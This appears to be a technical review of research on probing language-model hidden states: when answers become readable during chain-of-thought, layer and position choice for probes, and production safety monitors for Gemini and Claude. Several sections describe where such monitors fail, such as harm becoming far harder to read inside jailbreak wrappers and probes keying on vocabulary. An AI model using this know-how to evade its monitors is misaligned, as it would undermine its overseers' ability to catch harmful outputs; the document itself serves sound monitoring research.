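3. A text monitor, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the reasoning so far and says which letter the model has settled on, if any.

On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probe and forced answering were far above chance from the start, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance for DeepSeek-R1 and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in writing after its answer can be read from its activations. Their measure compares how fast the probe's and monitor's accuracies rise, and a value near zero means they rise at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1,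 it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the values were closer together, at 0.435 and 0.227 respectively.

Forced answers come from the model's own output, so the early readings on MMLU can't be a product of the probe's computation alone. Accuracy still depends heavily on the choice of probe. In a summary of its study *Reasoning Theater*, the interpretability company Goodfire reports an average accuracy on MMLU of 88% for the best attention probe and 32% for the best linear probe on a single token. Single-token probes had worked well for tool use, possibly because "call a tool" means the same thing in every prompt, whereas "B" stands for a different answer in each question.

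The probe's prediction stayed the same during one of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU answers and changed during another. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed above 90% throughout. On a question about what a line of Python 3 code prints, the probe's confidence in option B, which would be right in Python 2, rose to 90%. At step 38, the model's reasoning identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. Stopping at step 37 and taking the probe's answer would therefore have given the option that the model was about to abandon.

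Signs of doubt in the text carry some information. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations were less than half as common in those traces as in the rest (0.020 versus 0.045 per step). Their timing was less informative, since they didn't consistently come just before or after a shift in the probe's reading.

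Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved 33% with no loss of accuracy, according to Goodfire. So even on hard questions, some of the reasoning comes after the probe can read the answer.

### Answers that the model works out as it writes

Multi-step arithmetic gives a different result. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave nine models problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?" with three worked examples. The models wrote out each step, "B=5" and then "A=1+5", before the answer. Kudo and colleagues used linear probes to try to read the value of each variable at every layer and position. The table shows the range of the best probe accuracy across the nine models, before and during the written steps.

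| Value to read | Before the written steps | During them |
|---|---|---|
| B, which takes one addition | 29–67% | 95–100% |
| A, the final answer, which takes two | 18–26% | 93–100% |

Even when the answer took a single addition, the probes on Qwen2.5-7B reached only 36% accuracy before the written steps. Llama-3-8B can do such sums in one forward pass when the next token has to be the answer. Here the next token only has to begin the written steps, and the models mostly didn't compute the sum until the position where it was needed.

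Kudo and colleagues then patched in states from a different problem, one equation and four layers at a time, while keeping the written text fixed. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching the written steps could change the final answer to that of the other problem, but patching the problem statement had little effect. Most of the patches that worked were at the equation containing the target number or at the most recent earlier equation that supplied a value it needed. This is good evidence that the model relies on its written steps. It doesn't show what the model would have answered without them, because "B=5" stayed in the text even when the states of the problem statement were patched.

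A model can also take intermediate steps without writing them. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer transformer to replace written steps with six internal vectors. On two-step calculations, the result of the first step could be read from all six vectors. The last input went directly to the answer position, where the model completed the calculation by combining it with that result. With four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate results remained readable.

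### Moving a reasoning state into a direct answer

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used patching to find out which parts of a written solution help most. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve GSM8K maths problems with written working. Then they asked for the answer alone, replaced the state at the end of that prompt with the same-layer state of one token from the working, and let the model continue.

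| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with written working | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy when asked for the answer alone | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Problems that at least one patch solved | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Success of patches from early / middle / late layers | 19.6 / 31.4 / 30.0% | 24.9 / 27.9 / 33.8% |
| Success of patches from first / last quarter of the working | 33.6 / 22.0% | 36.0 / 23.2% |
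| Success of patches from verbs / numbers used in a calculation | 41.8 / 13.2% | 47.4 / 11.5% |

The figures above 99% are less impressive than they look because a 200-token solution allows about 3,200 patches in Llama, and only one has to succeed. Random vectors of the same length still led to a correct solution in 20.7% of the cases where a patch had worked, so disturbance explains some of the successes but not most.

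Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that single states contain enough information to solve the problem. However, the patched model was free to write out its working, and a patch may have helped mainly by prompting it to write more. Qwen's results support this reading, because its best layer was the final one, with a success rate of 35.3%, and a patch there can affect only the next token. The model generated the rest of the solution after that one change. This would also explain why states from verbs worked better than states from numbers, and early tokens better than late ones. A state from early in a sentence of explanation leads to more explanation, whereas a state from a number tends to produce a short answer. Patches from early tokens also needed longer generations to succeed. Llama's best layer was 17 of 32, and a state patched there enters the cache, so it could carry more of the solution.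 Scoring only the answers that models give immediately after a patch would show how much of the solution the state carries.

### When a readable answer counts as a commitment

Dalton (2026) argues in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* that getting an answer from a model early doesn't show that the model has settled on it. Dalton tested three training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on long additions, cutting off the written working after each step and asking for the answer immediately. The models gave many correct answers before writing any working. Accuracy then dropped sharply, stayed low or unstable for much of the working, and recovered near the end.

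Dalton counts a model as committed from the first cut after which its answer is always right. If $A_j$ is 1 when the answer at cut $j$ is right, that cut is

$$k^* = \min\{k : A_j = 1 \text{ for every } j \ge k\}.$$

Halfway through the working, at most 18.8% of cases had reached this point in any combination of models. By the end, between 40% and 84% had. The measure is strict, since a single error resets it and cases where the model settles on a wrong answer never count. Dalton points out that stopping a column sum halfway may also prompt the model to report a partial result even though it could still work out the total.

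A separate experiment avoids that problem. Dalton took ten sums that the model got right without working at both the first and last training stages, then gave it complete working that ended in a wrong answer. The model repeated the wrong answer on all ten sums at the first stage and on seven at the last. The written working could therefore override a right answer that the model could produce without it.

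Dalton proposes comparing a probe's early reading with three other measurements:

1. The model's own answer margin, meaning how strongly it prefers that answer over the alternatives if it has to answer now.
2. Persistence, meaning whether the preference survives at every later point in the reasoning.
3. Causal interventions, which test whether changing the information changes the answer.

The Python example has a high probe reading but fails the second test. Dalton's probes for carried digits were about 72% accurate at the end of the prompt, against a baseline of 55–57%, but they fail the third test because pushing the states along the probe's direction did not make the models answer as if the carry had changed.

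Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, turn the first two tests into an exact definition for yes-or-no questions. At each token $t$, they calculate the log-probability of continuing with "yes" minus that of continuing with "no", and call the difference $\delta_t$. The answer onset $\tau_{\text{onset}}$ is the first token at which a reader could tell the verdict. If $a_t$ is the answer that $\delta_t$ favours and $a^*$ the final one, the commitment time is

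$$\tau_{\text{commit}} = \min\{t<\tau_{\text{onset}} : |\delta_t|\ge 2 \text{ and } a_s = a^* \text{ for all } s \text{ from } t \text{ up to the onset}\}.$$

A $\delta_t$ of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%. The lead is $\tau_{\text{onset}}-\tau_{\text{commit}}$. Suppose a model writes "yes" at token 9, and $\delta$ at tokens 1 to 8 is 0.5, −1, 2.5, −0.3, 1, 2.2, 3 and 4. The model commits at token 6, so the lead is three tokens. The commitment point can be identified only in hindsight, because the preference was also strong at token 3 but reversed at token 4, and a live monitor would have acted too soon.

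When Qwen3-4B had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even, it committed to an answer an average of 17 tokens before the verdict, which came at token 43. When it had to say whether one sum was larger than another, it committed an average of 31 tokens before the verdict, which came at token 37. The model may settle the comparison sooner because a rough estimate is often enough, whereas whether a sum is even depends on every number in it. Zhang and colleagues found that the measure follows the model's eventual answer and not the truth, since in eight wrong responses the model had committed to the wrong answer about 19 tokens ahead. In the third test, pushing the hidden states shifted $\delta$ slightly but did not reliably change the written verdict.

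### The next word as a rival explanation

A probe that seems to read the final answer may be detecting a word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated these two possibilities using puzzles in which the model considers several candidates. They took responses from Qwen3.5-4B that ended with the right answer and chose points where the model was about to name a wrong candidate for the first time and had not yet named the right one. At each point, they used one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another to predict the final answer.

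| Model | Next candidate read correctly (chance) | Final answer read correctly (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

The final answer became readable only as the model was about to state it. In Qwen3.5-4B, the answer could be read with 18% accuracy sixteen tokens before it appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues swapped the state before one candidate's name with the state before another's. This changed the next name in 70% of cases, but the final answer in only 0.5%.

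On MMLU questions, they found the reverse. An attention probe over all of Qwen3-8B's reasoning so far predicted the final answer with accuracy 63 percentage points above the baseline, compared with 23 points for the next letter the model would mention. It could predict the final answer even before the model had mentioned any letter. When the model was wrong, the probe usually gave the model's wrong answer and rarely the right one. The next word therefore can't explain the early readings on recall questions in general. The model, task, positions and probe all differed between the two experiments, and an attempt at a matched comparison failed because some probes didn't train properly.

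### One jump, then a long tail

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for commitment in problems where reasoning helps. They left out every problem that the model could solve without it. For the rest, they cut the reasoning after each sentence $i$, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

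$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on competition maths, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. Before the boundary, the model often assigned some confidence to one or more other answers and then dropped them. After the boundary, confidence never fell back below the halfway mark between its starting and final levels.

To test whether the text after the boundary matters, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in it. With a fifth of the numbers changed, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when the changes came before the boundary. With half changed, the figures were 72% and 27%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the model still had the intact earlier reasoning when the later text was changed, but had only the damaged part when the earlier text was changed. Changing half the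 numbers in the later text still changed the answer in 28% of runs, so that text does affect the answer. The model may copy its answer from the last place where the number appears.

Other studies also report long stretches of reasoning after the answer is available. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, found that 52–88% of reasoning tokens came after the answer could be recovered from a partial trace. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that models' internal commitment to an answer coincided with its appearance in the text on only 61.9% of steps.

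### Recall, computation and the model's reach

The results depend mainly on whether the model can get the answer from the prompt in one pass. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence because it applied the same method to the same models on 12 tasks. Small adapters were trained to predict the final answer from single states in Qwen3-32B and in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the tasks. One task asks whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. For the smaller model, the adapters' accuracy stayed at about 50%, the rate expected from guessing, until the last count, after which it passed 90%. On simpler tasks, early states gave a rough indication of the answer, but the prediction became stable only near the end of the reasoning. Xu and colleagues suggest that the early signal comes from pattern matching rather than a worked-out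 plan.

Kudo and colleagues cite a similar contrast in a 2025 study by Cox. Probes could predict the answers to sports questions before the reasoning began, but did poorly on a logic task that required several steps.

What counts as recall also depends on the model, since a small model may have to reason towards a fact that a large one can recall. On the same MMLU questions, Boppana and colleagues could read the full DeepSeek-R1's answers almost from the start of its reasoning. For smaller models trained on its outputs, the accuracy of these readings rose late, and for the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, it stayed near chance until the second half of the reasoning.

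A model that can answer at once doesn't always settle on its answer early when it reasons in writing, though. Olmo could do many additions without working, but writing out the steps made its answer unstable until near the end. This may be especially common in tasks where intermediate results look like answers, since the model could give a partial sum in place of the total.

How much a model writes after reaching its answer also affects the figures. On the same four sets of problems, Scalena and colleagues found the commitment boundary 13–23% of the way through the reasoning in Gemma 4 and 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b. They conclude that the model family matters more than the difficulty of the task. But these positions are percentages of the whole trace, so a model that rechecks its work at length will have an earlier boundary even if it takes just as many tokens to reach its answer. Counting the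 tokens before the boundary would show whether Gemma takes fewer tokens to reach its answer or only writes more afterwards.

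## Which layer and position a probe reads best

A probe works well wherever a property is easy to separate from the rest of the state. That may be at another layer or token than the last layer at the answer-start position, even though the transformer design guarantees that a whole-state swap works there.

### How researchers train and score a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's states distinguish true statements from false ones. They collect labelled statements, run the model on each, and save the state $h$ at one layer and one position. A linear probe has one weight for each number in that state, plus an offset $b$, and converts the weighted sum into a probability:

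$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only $w$ and $b$. With $y_i=1$ for a false statement and 0 for a true one, it minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\lambda\|w\|^2.$$

The last term penalises large weights. This matters because a state has thousands of numbers, and when there are fewer training examples than numbers in the state, some set of weights can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random.

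To choose a layer, researchers train a separate probe on each of several layers and compare the probes on examples they kept out of training. They then score the best probe on a separate test set, because if they had used that set to choose the layer, the best score would be partly luck.

The usual measure of a probe's accuracy is AUROC. Suppose a probe gives two false statements scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three true ones scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The false statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one false and one true statement, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The probe error is 1 minus the AUROC, here 0.17, and guessing gives an error of 0.5.

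### The best layer is usually below the last

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) tests layers and positions separately on a large set of factual statements. Each true statement is paired with a false one that differs only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps". The statements cover 37 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and political parties, and the kinds in the test set don't appear in the training set.

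Each statement appears in a user's turn, and the probe reads the state at the line break after the assistant header, the answer-start position. The table shows the results for seven Qwen2.5 base models with 100,000 training labels.

| Model | Best layer | Share of depth | Extra error at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 16 of 24 | 67% | 0.084 |
| 1.5B | 18 of 28 | 64% | 0.085 |
| 3B | 27 of 36 | 75% | 0.056 |
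| 7B | 19 of 28 | 68% | 0.049 |
| 14B | 31 of 48 | 65% | 0.022 |
| 32B | 45 of 64 | 70% | 0.025 |
| 72B | 64 of 80 | 80% | 0.018 |

At the first layer, the probes performed close to chance, with errors of 0.40 to 0.48. In every model, the error fell to its lowest point between 64% and 80% of the way through the layers and then rose again.

Probe error probably rises near the top because those layers are preparing the next token. Whether a user's statement is true may have little bearing on the first word of the reply, so the last layers may not need to keep that information easy to read. It may still be in the residual stream, but mixed with other content. The last layer's disadvantage is smaller in the larger models, but so is the total error, which is about 0.06 for the 72B model with a million labels, so a difference of 0.018 is still a sizeable part of it.

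Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, found similar depths for a different kind of probe, which predicts how badly a model will do on the next token of ordinary text, beyond what can be predicted from its confidence. In nine of 13 models, the best layer lay between 53% and 81% of depth. Two Gemma models peaked earlier, at 4% and 18%, and in two Llama models no layer worked well.

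Instruction tuning may make a later layer the best one to probe. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) compared layers on 14 categories of harmful content. Their classifier uses two linear boundaries instead of one and flags any state that crosses either. They measured whether accuracy rises with depth using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if accuracy rises from each tested layer to the next and about 0 if there is no trend.

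| Model | Correlation between layer and accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 0.929 | 0.001 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct | 0.661 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | −0.210 | 0.587 |

Uehara and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning concentrates safety information in later layers, but the evidence is thin. They compared tuned and base versions of only one model, and the 95% intervals for its two correlations overlap widely (−0.05 to 0.93 and −0.79 to 0.56). The differences between layers are also small, which a rank correlation doesn't show. Accuracy varied by about 3 percentage points between layers of the same model, compared with about 8 points between models. Even in the tuned 9B model, the best layer was 30 of 32, not the last.

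Instruction tuning seems to make some properties easier to read. Wu and Wei also probed the instruction-tuned version of each Qwen2.5 model. With 100,000 labels, probe error on the truth task was 0.60 to 0.87 times the base model's at every size. In OLMo-3, most of the gain appeared after the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns from example responses. These results show that truth becomes easier to read, but they don't show that the best layer changes.

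The choice of model often matters more than small adjustments to the layer. With a million labels, each doubling of Qwen2.5's size cut the last-token probe's error by about 18%. A team that has to monitor a particular model can't choose its size, but it can move the probe down from the last layer with almost no extra work.

### One position or many

A probe can also combine states from several positions. Wu and Wei compared three ways of reading the last 64 positions at one layer. All three have the form

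$$s = w\cdot\sum_{t}\alpha_t h_t + b, \qquad \sum_t\alpha_t=1,$$

and differ only in the position weights $\alpha_t$. The last-token probe puts all the weight on the final position, the mean gives each position 1/64, and the third version learns the weights from the labelled examples. They tried this on three Qwen2.5 models, choosing among layers at 60%, 70% and 80% of depth.

| | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
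|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of the last token with 100 labels | 0.028 | 0.057 | 0.065 |
| Number of labels at which learned weights take the lead | 3,162 | 1,000 | 316 |
| Lead of learned weights with 10,000 labels | 0.046 | 0.040 | 0.025 |

With few labels, a probe can't reliably learn both what to read and which positions to read it from. The last position is then a good default, because attention has already gathered information from the whole prompt there. With more labels, the probe can learn which other positions help. The statements are short, so the 64 positions usually include the word that makes a statement true or false. In the 32B model, the lead of learned weights, measured as a difference in probe error, shrank to 0.008 with a million labels, so with enough labels a probe can get most of what it needs from a single state.

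Wu and Wei replaced the linear probe on the last token's state with small neural networks that had one hidden layer of 16, 64 or 256 units. With a million labels, this lowered AUROC by 0.001 to 0.004 on average over 13 base models. On this task, the last-token probe seems to be limited by missing information from other positions rather than by being linear.

Generated text gives a probe more positions to combine. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described in 1,024 image captions. They took the last-layer state at each of the first 128 generated tokens and tested how well single states and averages of states captured the scenes.

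Their test uses no labels. For every pair of captions $i$ and $j$, they calculated how similar the language model's vectors $u_i$ and $u_j$ are, and how similar the vectors $v_i$ and $v_j$ are that a vision model gives the matching images:

$$K_{ij}=u_i\cdot u_j, \qquad L_{ij}=v_i\cdot v_j.$$

They then measured how well the two tables of similarities agree. A high score means the language model places two captions close together when their images look alike.

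The average over all generated tokens scored 0.410, higher than the state at any single token. The average over prompt tokens scored 0.184, no better than the best single tokens near the end of the prompt. The causal mask helps explain the difference, since every generated token can draw on the whole caption, unlike early prompt tokens. The model usually began with generic remarks, then repeated the prompt, recalled relevant facts and finally described the scene. Agreement with the images rose as the text became more specific. Combining the first, middle and last thirds of the text also worked better than using any one third on maths problems, science questions and proteins.

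This result supports averaging states over a response, but the study measures overall similarity of meaning, not how well a probe detects a particular property. Its main results also use the last layer, where each state mostly reflects the next word. Averaging cancels much of that word-by-word variation, so it may help less at middle layers. Averaging could also hide a property that appears at only one token, such as a single wrong name in a long answer.

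### Reading at the answer itself

Probes for factual errors often work best at the token that states the fact. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) introduced probes at the "exact answer tokens", the part of a response that an evaluator would check, such as "Canberra" in "The capital of Australia is Canberra." Probes predicted correctness well immediately after the prompt, less well as the response went on, and best at the exact answer tokens. They improved again near the end of the response, but not to the same level. This pattern held for nearly all the datasets and models in the study, and middle to later layers usually worked best.

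The paper interprets the early signal as a sign of whether the model can answer the question at all. This makes sense because the state before the answer can't reflect which token the sampling routine will draw, while the state at "Canberra" can reflect both the question and the answer the model gave. Yeom and colleagues similarly found that the model's output probabilities predicted correctness best at the step where the model chose the answer.

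*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) builds on this result and adds exact question tokens, such as "South Carolina" and "capital" in a question about the capital of South Carolina. Exact tokens are hard to find in live use. A researcher can mark "Canberra" after the answer is written, but a monitor reading a long response has to work out which words are factual claims. The end of the answer is easier to find, and the model's assessment of the answer may already be represented there.

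### Confidence gathered after the answer

The best evidence for such a judgement comes from Kumaran and colleagues. Their trivia experiments on Gemma 3 27B showed that the model's stated confidence depends on the line break after the answer and on a later colon. The study also compares these positions with the one from which the model produces the answer.

The steering experiment pushed the model's states along directions that separate high-confidence cases from low-confidence ones. This changed the stated confidence most in layers 21 to 25 at the line break, and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon, where the model states its confidence. The last layer is 61, so the judgement reaches the colon only about halfway through the layers.

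Patching gave the same order. The experimenters replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which made the model report the lowest confidence level on questions where it had been highly confident. Restoring the original state at the line break recovered part of the confidence, most at layer 25. Restoring the colon's state recovered nearly all of it, but only after layer 30.

Those results could also mean that the line break stores the answer and that the model judges it later, at the colon. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues swapped line-break states between questions. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the stated confidence on a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it. The effect peaked at layer 26 and was larger than the disruption from swapping states between two questions with the same level of confidence. The state at the line break therefore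 contains a judgement that the model can apply to another answer.

Steering, patching or disrupting the state at the answer-start position (the last colon before the answer) changed the stated confidence no more than the same intervention at a control position. A probe at the answer-start position explained about 20% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with about 75% at the line break. Steering was also ineffective at the first answer token, but it worked at the last one. This model does not keep its judgement of the answer at the position that produces the answer.

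The null result rules out only a strong effect through the cached states alone. The answer was already written in the prompt, so an intervention at the answer-start position couldn't change it. In ordinary use, altering that state could change the model's answer, and its confidence would then change too. At the last layer, the transformer design guarantees that there is no effect through the cached states.

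The line-break state at layer 40 explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10%. The judgement therefore reflects more than those probabilities, but it isn't more accurate. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence. The internal signal may therefore add nothing to an error detector, so anyone building one would need to compare a probe with token probabilities first.

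The line break also played a special role in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on maths problems and MMLU. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, swapping states at the line break still changed confidence, but disrupting the state there had little effect. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to the written reasoning, which spreads the same information over many tokens.

### Harmful requests and harmful responses

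A safety probe may have to detect a harmful request, a coming refusal or a harmful response. These don't always occur together, because a model may refuse a harmful request or comply with it after a jailbreak, which is text meant to bypass the model's safety training. A probe trained on harmful and harmless requests could learn to detect a coming refusal instead of harm in the request.

Wu and Wei control for part of this problem. Their jailbreak examples place a harmful request and a nearly identical harmless one inside the same wrapper, and both end with the reply "I can't help with that." The written refusal can't reveal the label, so any remaining difference must come from elsewhere, which may include the model's internal tendency to refuse. Harm was much harder to read inside a jailbreak. A probe on all layers of Qwen2.5-14B needed about 460 labels to reach an error of 0.10 on plain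 requests and about 96,000 on jailbreaks.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSight*, try to forecast a harmful response from the state at the first answer token. That state already reflects which token the sampling routine picked. They let Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B write complete responses and kept those on which three judge models agreed. Their method then works in four steps:

1. At each layer, train a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and keep the numbers in the state with the largest weights.
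2. Group numbers that rise and fall together across the training examples, and average each group.
3. Join the results from all selected layers, giving more weight to layers that did well on validation data.
4. Train a small neural network on the combined vector.

The scores below are F1, which combines the share of harmful cases a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Here F1 appears to be averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, so a detector that flags nothing can score nearly 50. Latent Guard uses the ordinary hidden states at the same token. Mistral-Small-24B reads the prompt and the first ten tokens of the response.

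| Test set, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ForeSight | Latent Guard | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | 78.5 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| S-Eval | 73.7 | 64.0 | 46.5 |
| CatQA | 63.7 | 70.5 | 54.9 |
| ToxicChat | 79.3 | 67.9 | 74.1 |
| WildJailbreak | 70.5 | 44.1 | 59.4 |

The Llama results suggest that the state at the first token carries some information about the rest of the response. The Qwen3-8B results look better but are based on very few harmful responses. On HarmEval, ForeSight's F1 of 83.1 and accuracy of 98.9% are what a detector would get if only one of 94 responses were harmful, and it caught that one but wrongly flagged one harmless response.

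It is also unclear how much information the hidden state adds to the visible words. As a control, the researchers trained RoBERTa, a text classifier, on the first ten tokens of the same responses. On HarmEval, its scores for both models match those of a classifier that never flags a response, so it probably didn't learn the task.

When the researchers trained ForeSight on one dataset and tested it on the other four, its average F1 fell from 73 to 52 for Llama and from 77 to 63 for Qwen. It still did better than the other trained methods, but 52 is close to what a detector can get by flagging nothing. A probe that reads this early may therefore learn a good deal about the style of a particular dataset.

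### Words and confidence behind a high score

A probe can score well by picking up the vocabulary of harmful requests. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) tested probes on instructions such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. In four language and vision-language models, the probes separated harmful from harmless instructions with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.97 to 1.00 on the same instructions, so the probes' scores are little evidence that they detected the intention behind a request.

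Wu and Wei found the same weakness in public safety datasets. A classifier based only on words and word pairs had an AUROC of at least 0.70 on all 14 datasets where they could run the test, and it was close to perfect on some. So their own examples come in closely matched pairs. One request asks which printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes at home, and the harmless version replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money".

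AUROC also doesn't measure how well a probe performs at a particular alarm threshold. In $\pi_{0.5}$, a robot model that Karne and Balaji tested, a probe ranked bluntly harmful instructions above harmless ones with an AUROC of about 0.97. At a threshold that flagged 2% of the harmless instructions, it caught only 16% of the harmful ones. They set the threshold using few harmless examples, so the exact rate is uncertain.

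The model's confidence in its next token can inflate a score too. Carmichael studied this with probes that predict the loss at each token, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The raw correlation between probe score $s$ and loss $\ell$ mixes two things, because a probe can do well just by reading how confident the model is. Carmichael therefore converted all the measures to ranks and removed the part of $s$ and $\ell$ that confidence and the length of the state vector can predict. The remaining correlation is

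$$\rho_{\text{partial}}=\mathrm{corr}(s-\hat s,\;\ell-\hat\ell),$$

where $\hat s$ and $\hat\ell$ are the predictions from those two controls.

The controls lowered the correlation in the smallest GPT-2 from 0.549 to 0.282, and controlling for confidence accounted for nearly all of the drop. Across 13 models in six families, the controls removed an average of 57.7% of the raw correlation, ranging from 21% to 76% for individual models.

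We shouldn't assume that share holds for probes of truth or harm. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it is closely related to confidence by definition. Whether a request is harmful has no such built-in link to confidence. In Gemma, token probabilities explained only a small part of the variation in stated confidence. Each new probe needs the same control, because output confidence is available without a probe and a probe is useful only for what it adds.

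The signal that remains after the control can still be useful, and some of it is easier to read from layers before the last one. In the same GPT-2 model, Carmichael trained a small neural network to predict the loss from the last layer and controlled for its predictions as well. The probe at layer 8 of 12 still had a correlation of about 0.10, so the middle layer had information that this network didn't recover from the last one.

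In some models, very little correlation remained at any layer. The remaining correlation was 0.263 in Qwen2.5-3B but 0.091 in Llama-3.2-3B, where no layer exceeded 0.12. Among the Pythia models, it was about 0.10 in all three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, and between 0.21 and 0.38 in the six other models. Carmichael concludes that architecture determines whether the signal survives training. But one of the affected models had a strong signal early in training, lost it, regained it for a time and ended without it, so the outcome may also depend on when training stops.

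### Readable early, effective late

Passing these controls doesn't show that the model uses the information a probe reads. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) looked for the layer where a model uses its impression of the person it is talking to. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct write 28 conversations in which two people plan a research project. Each speaker was a high-school student, junior researcher, researcher or professor, but never stated any credentials. The probes read the position just before the model's next turn to predict the partner's level.

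Accuracy for the partner's expertise was highest at layer 8 of 80, at 0.79 compared with 0.25 for guessing, and fell to near chance by layer 40. Accuracy for the speaker's own level, which the instructions describe directly, stayed above 0.60 at every layer. The best depth therefore depends heavily on the property, and a probe placed by a rule such as "about 70% of the way up" would have missed the partner's expertise.

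The causal test used pairs of conversations that differed only in one speaker's level. At a chosen layer, it added the difference between their states to one of the two states. The effect was the usual restoration score, with the logit difference replaced by how confident a probe near the top of the model was in the source conversation's level. This score was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40. Late patches also replaced about one in three of the model's five most likely next tokens, while patches at layer 8 left them almost unchanged.

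Part of this contrast follows from the design of the transformer. Adding the whole difference replaces the entire state, which must succeed at the top layer. The effect at layer 8 could be low because later layers can still attend to the original partner's words at other positions. The model may well use the information present by layer 8, but take it from those words.

The fall in probe accuracy is also uncertain. Each probe had only 56 examples, each a state of 8,192 numbers, so it could easily miss a weaker signal in the later layers. Okamoto and Sarti describe the study as an initial demonstration on one model and synthetic conversations.

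Their practical advice is to intervene in the second half of the network, rather than at the most readable layer, to steer behaviour that depends on a partner's expertise. The patching results support this for the position they tested. A monitor doesn't have to change the response, so it can read the partner's expertise at layer 8 even if altering that state would have no effect.

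## Where deployed monitors read, and how to choose

A monitor on live traffic has to score every exchange using little compute and with few false alarms, sometimes before the user has read the response. Google and Anthropic have both published detailed accounts of the probes they built for this, and neither company reads only the last layer at the answer-start position.

### Probes for Gemini and Claude

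Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probe reads one layer, halfway up the model, at every token of the user's input. A small network turns the state at token $j$ into a value $v_j$ and a weight $\alpha_j$. The probe averages the values over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. With a single set of weights, the score is

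$$s=\max_t\;\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}.$$

They set the threshold using separate validation prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. In a two-stage version, the probe classifies the clear cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies prompts whose probe scores fall between two thresholds.

Anthropic's probe, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), covers weapons of mass destruction and also monitors the response. As the model writes, this linear probe scores each token from one long vector that joins the states of all layers. When a running average of the scores passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

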